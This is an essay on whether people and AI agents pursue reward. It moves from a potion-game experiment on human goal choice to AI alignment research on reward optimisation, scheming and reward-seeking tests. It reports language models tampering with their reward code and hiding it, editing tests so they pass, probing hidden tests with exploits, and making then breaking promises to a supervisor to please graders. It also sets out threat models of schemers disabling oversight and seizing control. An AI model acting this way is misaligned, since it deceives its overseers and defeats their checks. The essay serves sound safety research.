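In 2021 Alexandr Ten and colleagues published an experiment in which people could move freely between four learning activities of varying difficulty. One was impossible to master because its answers were random. People tended to avoid activities they already did well, even though staying with the easiest one would have given them the most correct answers. The models that best explained their choices also included learning progress, so people were drawn to activities in which they were improving.

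Molinaro and colleagues tested this with goals that people chose for themselves. In their online game, 175 students played alchemists who could try to make any of six potions. Four potions needed two ingredients, the other two needed four, and the ingredients had to be added in the right order. On each of 144 attempts, a player chose a potion, added ingredients and saw whether the flask filled up. The full flask was the only reward for success.

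The recipes never changed, so a player who only wanted to fill flasks could find one two-step recipe and repeat it, succeeding every time. Most players didn't do this. They chose each four-step potion on about 19 per cent of attempts and each two-step potion on about 15 per cent, although they succeeded only 33 per cent of the time with the harder potions and 51 per cent with the easier ones. Random choice would have given each potion about 17 per cent, so players had a slight preference for harder goals.

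Molinaro and colleagues sorted the players into four groups by their behaviour, and the smallest group was an exception. Its eight members kept making the same few potions. They succeeded on about two thirds of their attempts, but on only 46 per cent in a final test that covered all the potions. Another group of 39 also favoured two-step potions, but they succeeded on only 18 per cent of their attempts and often changed potions, so they seem to have been confused or uninterested rather than looking for easy successes. Even counting all eight members of the smallest group, fewer than one in twenty players behaved as the argument about easy goals predicts.

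The researchers compared several explanations of how players chose their next potion. Ordinary learning progress, measured by changes in a player's success, best explained the choices of only about 12 per cent of players. For about 63 per cent, the best model combined past success with latent learning progress, which in this game depended on how many combinations the player had ruled out. Players tended to choose potions with few combinations left to try and to avoid potions they could already make.

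In the model, a solved potion has nothing left to discover, so if players had cared only about being close to a solution, they would have kept returning to potions they had solved. The players moved on because they also avoided goals at which they already succeeded. If each success brought the same reward and players chose their goals to collect it, we would expect them to repeat those goals instead.

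Players still gave up unusually little by choosing hard goals in this game. Each player had 144 attempts whichever potions she chose, so a four-step potion took a few more clicks but didn't leave her with fewer attempts. Someone who does a large jigsaw, by contrast, has fewer evenings left for smaller ones. Players who expected the final test also had a reason to learn every recipe. A stricter version of the game would limit the total time, make hard potions take longer and tell players that no test would follow.

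Even so, the unpaid choices are the clearest evidence that people don't usually drift towards easy goals. They count most strongly against the combined view that reaching any goal is equally rewarding and that people choose goals for that reward. Someone who thinks people maximise reward can drop the assumption of equal reward and argue that discovery is more rewarding than repetition. Gershman's rule has a similar implication, because a potion that a player has mastered can no longer surprise her. His mixed rule, however, implies that players who have solved everything will go back to the easiest potion. Some players who had learned every recipe instead began switching between potions, as if to practise remembering them.

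The view that goals create their own reward explains why filling an imaginary flask could matter to anyone, but its supporters need to add learning progress, or something like it, to explain why players moved on from a potion as soon as they could make it reliably. Turner could say that years of praise for learning new things had taught these students to value learning, though the experiment didn't examine their past. Many players also kept trying for the same potion until they had made it, and only then chose another. This fits the fourth position, which suggests that people stick with a goal and stop when they have done enough, but it would also be an efficient way to learn all six recipes.

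### An experiment to separate the four positions

Experimenters could use the potion game to tell these explanations apart if they measured reward before letting anyone choose. They could first assign each player easy and hard potions at random and record how much she enjoyed each success. They could also give half the players points for making hard potions and the other half points for making easy ones, then announce that the points had ended. Players would then choose freely and in private. Halfway through, the experimenters would reveal to each player a new potion of a kind she had particularly enjoyed making.

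| Position | What players should do |
|---|---|
| People maximise reward | Choose the potions they enjoyed most, and switch when the new one appears |
| Reward trains people, but they don't pursue it | Keep choosing the kind of potion that used to earn points, even if they enjoyed another kind more |
| Goals create their own reward | Enjoy making a potion more when it is their goal than when they make it by accident |
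| People maximise nothing | Stay with a potion that is going well enough, even after the new one appears |

More than one of these results could occur together, and a player's reported enjoyment may not match the learning signal in her brain. Scans like those McDougle and colleagues used would help show whether the two match. A player who keeps choosing potions that used to earn points might also be acting from habit. To check, the experimenters could change the ingredients and see whether she works out a new way to make the same potion or repeats the old steps.

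They could then add flat bonuses of different sizes. If a player chooses a goal of 50 without payment and 25 with a £10 bonus, the formula g = 50 − B/(2h) gives h, her enjoyment of difficulty, as 20p per unit. If she is maximising a fixed combination of money and enjoyment, she should then choose 37.5 when the bonus is £5. A player who chose 25 for both bonuses would fail this test, although a defender of the maximising hypothesis could explain either choice alone by saying that she likes a challenge.

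## Whether an agent trained on reward will pursue reward

Unlike researchers who study people, programmers who train an artificial agent usually know its reward function, because they wrote it. But whether the agent will pursue reward depends on how the reward function is connected to the agent.

### Agents that maximise reward by definition

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an ideal agent called AIXI. It considers every computer program that could have produced its experiences so far and gives each a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so simpler explanations count for more. It then picks the actions that bring the most reward on average under those weights. No real computer could run AIXI, because it would have to check infinitely many programs.

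Suppose AIXI controls Turner's robot, whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. For simplicity, suppose only two programs fit what has happened so far. In the first, 10 bits long, binned rubbish causes the reward directly. In the second, 12 bits long, the button causes it. The 2-bit difference gives the programs weights in the ratio 4 to 1, or 0.8 and 0.2. Binning another piece of rubbish brings a reward of 1 under either program. Grabbing the button and pressing it ten times brings 10 under the second program and nothing under the first, so its expected reward is 0.2 × 10 = 2. AIXI therefore grabs the button, although it assigns a probability of 0.8 to the button doing nothing. It does this because Hutter defined it as an agent that ranks plans by reward, not because it learned to prefer reward to tidiness.

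Some working programs maximise reward in this way on a small scale. For example, developers may have a language model (a program that has learned to produce text) write a hundred answers to the same question. A second program scores each answer with a reward function and shows the user only the one with the highest score. This search maximises reward even if the language model does not pursue reward.

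The Go program AlphaZero is harder to classify, because it looks ahead and prefers moves that lead to positions it rates highly. Turner denies that this amounts to pursuing reward, because the network that rates the positions learned from past rewards. If programmers reversed the rules after training, so that the loser received +1, the search would detect the change only when it looked ahead to the end of a game. Earlier in the game, AlphaZero would still choose moves that it rated as likely to win under the old rules.

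*Reward is not the optimization target* concerns a third kind of agent, a network that learns by *policy-gradient* methods. These methods raise or lower the network's tendency to act in certain ways:

change in weights = α × (reward − average reward) × (the direction that makes the action more likely)

The weights are the numbers that determine what the network does, and α is the learning rate. If an answer earns 1 when the average is 0.4, the network becomes more likely to give it, by an amount proportional to 0.6. Reward appears here only as a multiplier, and the network may never receive it as an input. If a programmer deleted the reward function after training, the network would behave as before, but the search through a hundred answers would stop working.

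### How training can produce a planner

The pseudonymous essayist gwern argues that this contrast does not always hold, because training on reward can produce a planner that pursues reward. He compares two networks that learn to choose between a left and a right lever. The first has no inputs. The left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0, so a policy-gradient method teaches the network to choose left. If the experimenters then stop the training and swap the rewards, the network keeps choosing left forever.

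The second network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input. After training on levers that swap from time to time, it chooses the wrong lever perhaps five times after a swap and then abruptly switches to the right one, even though its weights are now fixed.

An agent that kept track of the probabilities and wanted as much reward as possible would change levers after about five failures in a row. Suppose the good lever pays 80 per cent of the time and the bad one 20 per cent, and the chance that a swap has just happened is 1 in 1,000. A failure is four times as likely after a swap, so each one multiplies the odds of a swap by 4. After four failures the odds are 256 to 999, and after five they are 1,024 to 999, so a swap is now more likely than not.

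Gwern adds that if an input showed which lever currently gave reward, the network would learn to use that input and could switch levers without a single failure. He concludes that a training method that involves no planning can still produce something that plans. Natural selection, for example, involves no planning, but it produced people who try to win at Go.

This is good evidence that model-free training can produce an agent that pursues reward, but weaker evidence about how often it will. The second network could see its rewards, and it needed to track them because the levers kept changing. An agent whose tasks stay the same gains nothing by tracking reward. As gwern himself points out, there is also a simpler way to get the same result. A short rule such as "change after five failures" could replace the planner and collect about as much reward, without any model of where the reward comes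 from.

Seth Herd, who studied dopamine and human decisions as a neuroscientist, objects that Turner's argument covers only a limited class of agents. Turner restricts it to model-free methods, but Herd expects that any artificial agent capable enough to be dangerous will plan, as people do when a decision matters. If it picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, and predicts well, it will pursue reward. Herd thinks people do this too, but badly. For example, a man considering Nozick's experience machine pictures his family's grief so vividly that it outweighs the pleasant experiences, which he imagines less clearly. Herd expects a more capable agent to add up the rewards more accurately and so pursue them more strictly.

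If Herd is right, people who reason more carefully should be more willing to enter the machine. A survey could test this. But his argument assumes that a planner ranks its plans by predicted reward. If it ranked them by how well its dog would fare, greater intelligence would only make it better at looking after the dog. Herd says his answer rests on theory, and that some agents will pursue reward while others won't.

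### What Turner changed his mind about

By 2025 developers had often caught language models cheating on programming tasks, and some people asked whether this proved Turner wrong. He replied that "reward hacking", the usual term for such cheating, covers two things. In *specification gaming*, an agent finds an unintended way to complete the task, for example by writing a program that stores the test answers instead of computing them. In *reward optimisation*, the agent tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting its reward function to return the largest possible number. Turner says nearly all the cheating developers have seen is specification gaming, which his essay was not about.

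The line between the two isn't always clear. One critic mentions a model that was supposed to speed up a program and instead changed the timer to report zero. This looks like tampering with reward, although another commenter replied that a timer only supplies information to the reward function, as a camera might. A third commenter thinks that some models aim to "solve the task" in whatever sense the tests measure, and will try tricks that were never rewarded. Such a model might not pursue the reward signal at all, yet its goal would be closer to reward than to what its user wants.

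Turner also withdrew one of his arguments from 2022. He had reasoned that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent began to seek it early in training, when it wouldn't yet know what reward is. This seems reasonable for people, who care about their friends long before they hear about dopamine. But developers train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, some of it about reinforcement learning, before they begin to reward it. The model can therefore think about reward from the start of that later stage, and if those thoughts lead to successful answers, reward will strengthen them.

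He gives two more reasons why he now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022. Language models are trained on text saying that clever AI systems always try to get reward, and they may come to behave that way because they class themselves as clever AI systems. He also now thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimiser on its own. He made two predictions that a published result could refute. The first is that nobody will demonstrate an agent that meets all these conditions:

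- Given a clear choice, it takes more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward, more than 70 per cent of the time and across varied tasks.
- This comes from standard reinforcement learning, and not from instructions to maximise reward or training on examples of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

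Turner's second prediction is that, even if someone finds such an agent, nobody will show that reinforcement learning alone made it that way. Researchers could refute this by repeating the result in a model never trained on text about AI, by showing that the behaviour persists after they remove what the model has learned about badly behaved AI, or by credibly tracing the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone.

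These tests are clear, but the first is hard to meet. Turner accepts that an agent can choose its actions because they bring reward without tampering with anything, and that researchers have no reliable way to establish that this was its reason. Such an agent would not refute his prediction. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) have since tried to measure the motive more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

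### Several motives that earn the same reward

Suppose a language model learns to program in an environment where some tests are faulty, and it earns the most reward by writing whatever passes them. Several different motives would lead it to do so. The *behavioural selection model*, which appeared in December 2025, is a way of working out which of these motives training will favour. It does this by looking for patterns of thought that lead to actions that cause training to keep those patterns. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by the same writer, describes three prominent answers.

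| Type | What it wants | Why it passes the faulty tests | What it might do once in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or to survive the selection process | Passing brings reward | Find new ways to get a high score, including control of the grader |
| Schemer | Some long-term goal that needs power | Failing might lead developers to retrain it | Disable oversight when it can get away with it |
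| Kludge | A collection of things that went with reward in training | It has come to want to pass tests | Carry on with familiar tricks, and act less predictably in new settings |

All three behave the same way during training, so developers can't tell which one they have produced by looking at how much reward it earns. Similarly, curiosity and the desire for status both helped some of our ancestors, but today curiosity might lead a person to work in a laboratory, while the desire for status might lead them to build a large following on social media.

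So something other than reward must determine which motive the agent ends up with. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that simplicity matters. A single goal that applies everywhere is reinforced on every task, whereas each part of a kludge is reinforced only where it is useful. A schemer also has a single goal, but it must keep working out that reward serves that goal. If this extra reasoning never changes the schemer's behaviour in training, the reasoning may fade, leaving an agent that simply wants reward.

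Fitness-seekers can also differ in which reward they want. One might want the highest total reward for a whole *episode*, a stretch of work that shares a reward. Another might care only about the discounted reward that follows its present action. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 3 now or 4 two steps later, and the discount factor is 0.8. The first agent waits for the 4, while the second takes the 3, because 4 × 0.8² is only 2.56. If reward comes only once, at the end of the episode, and isn't discounted, the two agents behave alike. Redwood Research considers the second agent less likely to try to take over the world, because it could hardly do so with a single action.

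A third type of agent will give up reward, if necessary, to keep its present way of thinking influencing what the AI does. Developers might produce this type by accident. For example, they could offer a model control of an isolated copy of its own training, to see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. This is a little like offering someone Nozick's machine. A model that cared only about present reward would accept, and the developers could then train it to refuse. But this training might favour a model that refuses in order to survive, and such a model would be harder to detect.

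The behavioural selection model leaves out some possible causes of motivation. Its author now says that an agent's reflection on its own goals might matter more than anything in the model, and compares this to the influence of culture on people. Developers can also change how they train an agent so that the motive they want earns nearly as much reward as the others. The model is therefore more useful for listing possibilities to test than for predicting which will occur.

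### Too much learning or too little

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes asks what happens as a future AI continues to learn. He considers an AI that works somewhat like a brain, with one process that learns facts about the world and another that updates the AI's desires to match its reward function. In a person, being told the capital of Uganda changes only beliefs, while trying a new hobby and loving it creates a new desire.

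The longer the second process runs, the more closely the AI's desires match the reward function, including its mistakes. Suppose the programmers give reward when people express approval. An AI whose desires match this reward function perfectly might threaten people's families to make them approve. The obvious remedy is to stop updating the AI's desires before they match it so closely.

Byrnes doubts that stopping early would work, because the AI may learn the wrong desire first. An AI that misleads people gets a bad reaction only when they notice, so it is likely to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before it learns "don't mislead people", if it ever learns the second. A selective approach would prevent some updates and allow others. People do this when they avoid cigarettes so they don't become addicted, much as Turner's dog owner refuses the reward button.

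Byrnes thinks that human compassion also depends on selective updating. Suppose a magical being offered you a cup of bubble tea for your spouse if you pressed a button that destroyed a distant planet full of happy aliens. You would refuse, even though you have never met an alien, you would never see the result, and nobody would ever find out. He suggests that the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings when they are physically present, and stops updating that skill when they are absent. The skill still responds to the thought of someone suffering far away, so people don't learn that they can harm absent people without feeling bad. An AI whose reward depends only on what others can observe would learn that it can do unobserved harm without losing reward.

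A commenter objected that for most of history people lived alongside slaves and felt little compassion for them, and that modern concern for distant strangers comes largely from culture and argument. If so, reward explains less of human kindness than Byrnes thinks, and an AI that learns from human writing might acquire some of that kindness without a special reward function.

Stopping the updates will make the AI's final desires harder to predict than those of an AI that simply maximises its reward function, because they will depend on which desires it happened to acquire first. Byrnes worries more about desires based on vague concepts. Suppose programmers make an AI want "human flourishing" and then fix that desire. If a new technology makes people happier but less independent, the AI has to decide whether they are flourishing. A person would consult her own feelings about the case, but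 the AI may not have human feelings.

The same commenter replied that current language models already reason sensibly about strange moral cases. Byrnes answered that most of these cases aren't new to the models, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's opinions of it. He offers no solution to the trade-off. He also admits that the line between desires and behaviour is less clear in today's language models than in the AI he imagines, so it is uncertain how much of his argument applies to them.

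### Agents that write their own tasks

An agent that sets its own practice tasks has the same incentive to choose easy ones as the woman with the jigsaws. If it receives a reward of 1 for every task it solves, it gets the most reward by repeatedly asking itself what 1 + 1 is. If it can also write its own reward function, it doesn't need to solve anything, because it can give every answer the highest reward.

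Gershman describes how researchers have avoided this in programs that learn their own *loss function*, which measures error and so works like a reward function in reverse. The program learns in two loops. In the inner loop, it changes its weights, θ, to earn more of a reward that depends on adjustable settings, η. In the outer loop, it changes those settings according to how well the new weights perform on a task that the researchers have chosen:

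inner loop: θ′ = θ + α × (the direction in which the learned reward rises fastest)

outer loop: change η so as to raise J(θ′)

J is the score on the researchers' task. If the settings give everything a reward of 1, no change to the weights can increase the reward, so θ′ is the same as θ and J doesn't rise. Settings that reward better answers raise J, so the outer loop favours them. Gershman points out that a reward function learned in this way isn't truly the agent's own, because someone else's measure of success determines what it becomes.

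An agent rewarded for writing tasks of the right difficulty still needs an outside measure, because it can game the reward. Suppose the reward for writing a task is 4p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of solving it. This is 0 for tasks that the agent always or never solves, and 1 for those it solves half the time. The agent could get the full reward by asking itself to guess the result of a coin toss, which it would go on getting right half the time without learning anything. Rewarding improvement would rule out coin tosses, but the agent could fail on purpose at first, like the swimmer who swims slowly on Monday. Neither trick would raise its score on tasks that someone else had set.

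Another way to protect an agent from its own choices is to separate exploration from final behaviour. Gershman mentions a system from 2020 with two learners. One received reward for large prediction errors and chose the actions during training. The other learned from the same experience what earned the researchers' reward, and chose the actions during testing. The first could spend time on useless surprises without teaching the second to seek them.

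People usually have no experimenter to supply J, but Gershman suggests that in nature survival supplies it, because an animal that found it rewarding to fall off cliffs wouldn't live long. That prevents the worst self-chosen rewards, but it would do little to stop someone from doing the same small jigsaw every evening.

### Could a reward-motivated agent have enough?

Anyone who models an agent as wanting reward also has to decide how much it wants. Some AI safety researchers hope that reward-motivated AI systems will be more like the animals in Keramati and Gutkin's model, which can have enough reward, than like the pebble collector, because developers could then satisfy them with little reward.

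They propose promising the agent nearly the highest possible reward for every task, as long as nobody catches it undermining human control, with a small bonus for good work. Suppose the agent can want a reward of at most 1 from a task. Let q be its confidence that the developers will keep their promise, and p its chance of success if it tries to seize control of the reward. Leaving aside the bonus, cooperating is worth q and trying to seize control is worth p, so the agent cooperates as long as p is less than q. Without the promise, an agent that expected an average reward of 0.3 from honest work would try to seize control whenever p was above 0.3.

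The promise of a reward of 1 is no longer enough if the agent always wants more. If seizing control would bring a reward of 1,000, and the agent values reward in proportion to its size, even a 1 per cent chance of success is worth 10. A programmer can't rule this out by limiting the reward for each task to 1, because the agent may care about its total over many tasks and want more tasks.

Developers could find out which kind of agent they have by offering it a choice between a guaranteed reward, S, and a 90 per cent chance of the largest reward available, say 1,000. An agent whose satisfaction is proportional to reward will refuse any S below 900. If its satisfaction levels off, following the curve 1 − e^(−S), it will accept any S above about 2.3. The test works only if the agent believes the offer and has no reason to hide its preferences. The person who proposed the test tried a version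 of it twice on Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic. The model largely denied having preferences of this kind. It reluctantly chose a $50 gift to charity the first time and declined to choose the second time.

Even an agent that has enough reward may cause trouble if it has other motives. Suppose nine tenths of its motivation is for reward and one tenth is for power. Once it has enough reward, the desire for power may decide most of what it does. If the other tenth is instead a desire to help people, giving the agent enough reward could make it more helpful, particularly on work that nobody can check. An agent that wants its present weights to remain in use would be hard to satisfy, because developers would have to keep using them.

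Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests preparing for this during training. A spillway carries away excess water that might otherwise destroy a dam. Developers could similarly direct the effects of badly designed rewards into one harmless motive, so that those rewards don't reinforce more dangerous motives. If the harmless motive were a desire for a high score, developers could later satisfy it by promising the agent a high score.

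Satisfied agents might also stop trying. Developers could train them to work harder for the bonus, but the agents might then get used to the guaranteed reward, as people get used to a pay rise, and care less about losing it. Until tests show otherwise, it is therefore safer to assume that an agent motivated by reward will keep wanting more. Developers would have to repeat those tests after each round of training.

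## What tests of reward-seeking in language models have found

A language model may write good code to help its user, or to get a high score from what researchers call a *grader*, which may be a set of tests that the program has to pass or a second model that marks answers. Both motives produce the same code as long as the grader rewards good code. They lead to different behaviour only when the grader rewards something that users or developers don't want, so researchers have to create such a conflict and see whether the model does what the grader rewards or what those people want.

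### Letting a model edit its own reward

One test of reward-seeking is to let a model change its own reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic first trained language models on tasks that rewarded cheating, starting with flattery of a user's political views and moving on to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the models access to the code that calculated their reward. The models rewrote this code in well under 1 per cent of attempts, although no earlier task had taught them to, and sometimes hid what they had done. The experiment shows that learning small cheats can lead models to tamper with their reward, but the tampering was too rare to be much evidence of what usually motivates a model.

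In later work, models have learned to tamper more readily when tampering itself earned reward. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games, each with a loophole. In one, the model could change a score. Models often learned to use the loopholes, sometimes while their performance on the real task stayed the same or improved, so a developer who watched only that performance would have missed the exploits. The exploits carried over to other tasks only in limited ways. This is roughly what we would expect if the models had learned a collection of tricks, since a general desire for reward should carry over more widely.

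### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can also tell a model what the grader wants and see whether it complies. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports one example, chosen as an illustration, in which a version of OpenAI's o3 model was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But other models recognised such conflicts as tests. They sided with the user because they thought the real grader would reward them for it, so they appeared loyal to the user while still seeking approval.

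The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research (which tests AI models for deception), therefore changed the models' beliefs before testing them. They had a language model write thousands of fake memos, news articles, academic papers and textbooks that treated a claim as true, such as that OpenAI's graders reward single quotation marks in code. They then trained the model they were studying on these documents, much as developers first train a model on ordinary text. The documents described what graders rewarded but never how AI models behaved, so the model could not simply copy behaviour described in them.

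Early tests that gave a model one belief at a time failed. In one case, a model that had learned to please OpenAI's leaders read that a fictional European law required a certain style of code. It concluded that the leaders must support the law and adopted the style to please them. Similarly, a model that reads about a grader's preference may infer that users share it. Højmark and colleagues solved this by giving the grader and a rival opposite preferences and training two copies of each model, with the preferences swapped in the second copy.

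Suppose the first copy learns that graders want list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and that users want ordinary loops. The second copy learns the reverse. The measure is:

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them) − (rate of comprehensions when the user wants them)

If a model uses comprehensions 80 per cent of the time in the first copy and 30 per cent in the second, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that simply tends to use comprehensions would do so equally often in both copies, giving a gap of 0. A model that follows users' preferences over the grader's would have a negative gap.

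The researchers used three coding style choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should recover from errors or stop. They set the grader's preferences against those of users and OpenAI's leaders, and against the fictional European law, which served as a control because models had little reason to follow it.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training three copies of OpenAI's freely available model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards graders. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's preference for graders. Their explanation is plausible,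 because the copy leaned more towards users than the original did. Still, the results suggest that the method is better at detecting a change in whom a model favours than at measuring how strongly the model favours them.

### Successive versions of o3

OpenAI saved several versions of o3, known as *checkpoints*, while it trained the model by reinforcement learning to solve problems. Højmark and colleagues tested four, from early to late in that training. None had gone through safety training, unlike the o3 that OpenAI released.

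For each checkpoint they trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of rivals and two directions of preference. They ran the copies on 14 sets of programming tasks, ten of which involved an ethical conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report. They scored only the style of the code, not the model's response to the conflict.

They measured these gaps in log-odds, which make changes from different starting rates comparable. On this scale, a rise from 50 to 60 per cent counts the same as one from 90 to about 93 per cent, because both multiply the odds by 1.5. In percentage points, a style that a model already used almost all the time could show only a small increase.

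On average, the grader's advantage over each of its three rivals grew between the early and late checkpoints, and the researchers put the probability of a real increase at practically 1 in each case. The gaps among the three rivals changed much less. Those gaps should have grown too if the later checkpoints had merely become more obedient to whatever they had read about.

The trend was clear on short programming tasks, but the grader's advantage over users probably shrank on a set of tasks built around ethical dilemmas. The researchers don't know why. The models may have given the grader less weight on those tasks, or they may have recalled the fake documents less often.

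### Promises that depend on the grader

A preference for one kind of quotation mark is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment to test honesty instead. One copy of a checkpoint was given text saying that graders reward finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders demand honesty. The other was given text with the two preferences swapped. Each copy then received a programming task that it could finish only with a restricted tool. A supervisor would grant the access it needed only if it promised never to use that tool.

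| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when graders rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when graders rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint
had broken the promise at nearly the same high rate before it read any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. Reading that graders reward finishing the task hardly changed its behaviour. It did keep the promise after reading that graders reward honesty, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished.

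With the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest, no matter who was described as wanting honesty. This effect probably lowered both figures for the late checkpoint too, but it can't explain the 78-point difference between them.

In one transcript, which the researchers again chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leaders regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests and fail it if the work was unfinished, so it made the promise and broke it. In a second experiment, a model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report. The difference was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

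### Models that learned to cheat

Redwood Research, which compared fitness-seekers with schemers, had also trained two models in separate work on programming tasks that rewarded passing tests. Both had learned to get the reward by editing the tests. One was based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model's use of comprehensions followed the grader, as a difference between two rates averaged over the three rivals. In gpt-oss-120b, this difference rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the one that had learned to cheat. (The paper's abstract gives these figures as percentages.) In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood's researchers already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b internalised its training more, which fits its larger rise. But the fake documents were all about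 OpenAI's graders and leaders, so they may have had less effect on Kimi K2.5, which another company made.

None of the documents mentioned editing tests. Learning only to edit tests would not explain why the cheating models changed their programming style when they read about a grader's preferences, so they had probably learned something more general about satisfying graders.

OpenAI gave gpt-oss-120b safety training before releasing it, and the unmodified model still had a gap of 33 points. This suggests that a model can favour graders even after such training, at least on questions of style. The honesty results come only from o3 checkpoints that had no safety training, so they don't show how often the released o3 would break a promise to please a grader.

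### How far to trust the measurements

The late o3 checkpoint mentioned the contents of the documents in its reasoning more often than the early one did, so better recall, rather than a stronger tendency to favour graders, might explain why the grader's advantage grew. When asked directly, though, all four checkpoints recalled what graders wanted about equally well. The researchers also repeated the analysis using only answers in which a model had correctly recalled somebody's preference, and the grader's advantage still grew. This second check is weaker for the ten sets of tasks with an ethical conflict, because it left at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's answers.

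Another possibility is that as a model gets better at programming during training, it connects code more closely with graders, who deal with code, than with company leaders, who mostly don't. Højmark and colleagues suggest, but have not yet run, a test in which the grader conflicts with the official Python style guide, which is at least as closely connected with code. The results on ethical conflicts count somewhat against this explanation, although those tasks also involved writing code.

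The researchers didn't broadly compare the models' behaviour on unrelated tasks before and after training them on the fake documents, so the training may also have changed the models in unintended ways. They had to adjust the documents and the training many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the method failed. Future models might also realise the documents are fake. The upward trend comes from one training run of one model, and most of the tasks were short.

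Models may not fully accept such documents. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that training on synthetic documents did not protect models from the wider misbehaviour that can follow when they learn to exploit rewards. A model might therefore recall a claim, and even act on it in a test, without the claim much affecting what it learns later.

Other methods have produced similar evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of thinking about a grader in about 5 per cent of a sample of its training episodes. Anthropic detected these signs in the model's internal activity, so they don't depend on fake documents or on what the model wrote. Højmark and colleagues also report that suppressing the internal representation of the grader in a later model, Claude Fable 5, changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. But a model can think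 about a grader without wanting its approval, just as a student can know what an examiner likes and write something else.

Some models also try to find out how they will be scored. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. This doesn't show whether the model wanted a high score for its own sake.

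### Reward and its neighbours

Even if a model aims to satisfy its grader, it may not be aiming for reward. Redwood Research points out that reward is one step in a causal chain, and that a model could aim at any step: an answer meets the training criteria, the grader scores it, the training software uses the score as reward, the reward strengthens whatever produced the answer, and the developers eventually deploy the resulting model.

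Redwood imagines a bug that lets a model overwrite the number that training uses as reward, but leaves the tests failing and the recorded score low. A model seeking to maximise that number would use the bug, while one seeking a good recorded score would have no reason to. A model seeking to be deployed would probably leave the bug alone, because its developers might see the low score and choose another model.

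The July 2026 experiments can't distinguish between these models. Each would change its quotation marks to suit the grader, because satisfying the grader serves its aims. A schemer that wanted to avoid retraining until it could pursue its own goal would do the same. Højmark and colleagues accept this limit, and their definition of reward-seeking covers both models that want approval for its own sake and models that want it as a means to something else.

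The experiments make some explanations less likely. A narrow habit such as editing test files can't easily explain a new interest in quotation marks. Another explanation, described by Redwood, is that the model sincerely wants to help but has come to think that users want whatever gets rewarded. The documents in these experiments said that users wanted the opposite, so such a model should have sided with the users unless it didn't believe the documents.

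The same method could separate more of these aims if researchers put two links of the chain in conflict. For example, they could write in the documents that graders give full marks for single quotation marks, but that OpenAI withdraws any model that uses them. A model that cared only about its present reward would then use single quotation marks, while a schemer, or a model that wanted to stay in use, would use double ones.

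Another test could build on a message used in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), in which a man called John says that he grades the model's answers and marks it down for caution. A second version adds that he is off duty and isn't scoring the conversation. If a model drops its caution only when John is scoring, it is probably seeking a high score. If it drops its caution both times, it may be deferring to John as an authority. But Redwood Research warns that some reward-seekers may act as though they were in training whatever the evidence, because a model that wrongly assumed it wasn't in training would have lost reward. Such a model would also drop its caution both times.

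In October 2026 Apollo Research reported that another model, GLM-5.3, sometimes considers how its actions in training will shape its future behaviour. A model that cared only about its present reward would have little reason to do this. A model could consider its future behaviour without acting to protect it, but the finding weakens the assumption that any model that thinks about its training must be seeking reward.

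### Do the results meet Turner's test?

Turner's test is whether an agent reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. The experiments show something weaker, because none of them made the model choose between the two. In the test of promises, the model broke its word to finish the task, which also brought the reward, so it gave up honesty but not task completion. In the tests of style, it could finish the task either way and give up almost nothing to please the grader.

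The version of o3 that answered 4 comes closer, because it failed the user's task in order to satisfy a grader. But this is only one example, and the model may have been unsure which instruction was the real task.

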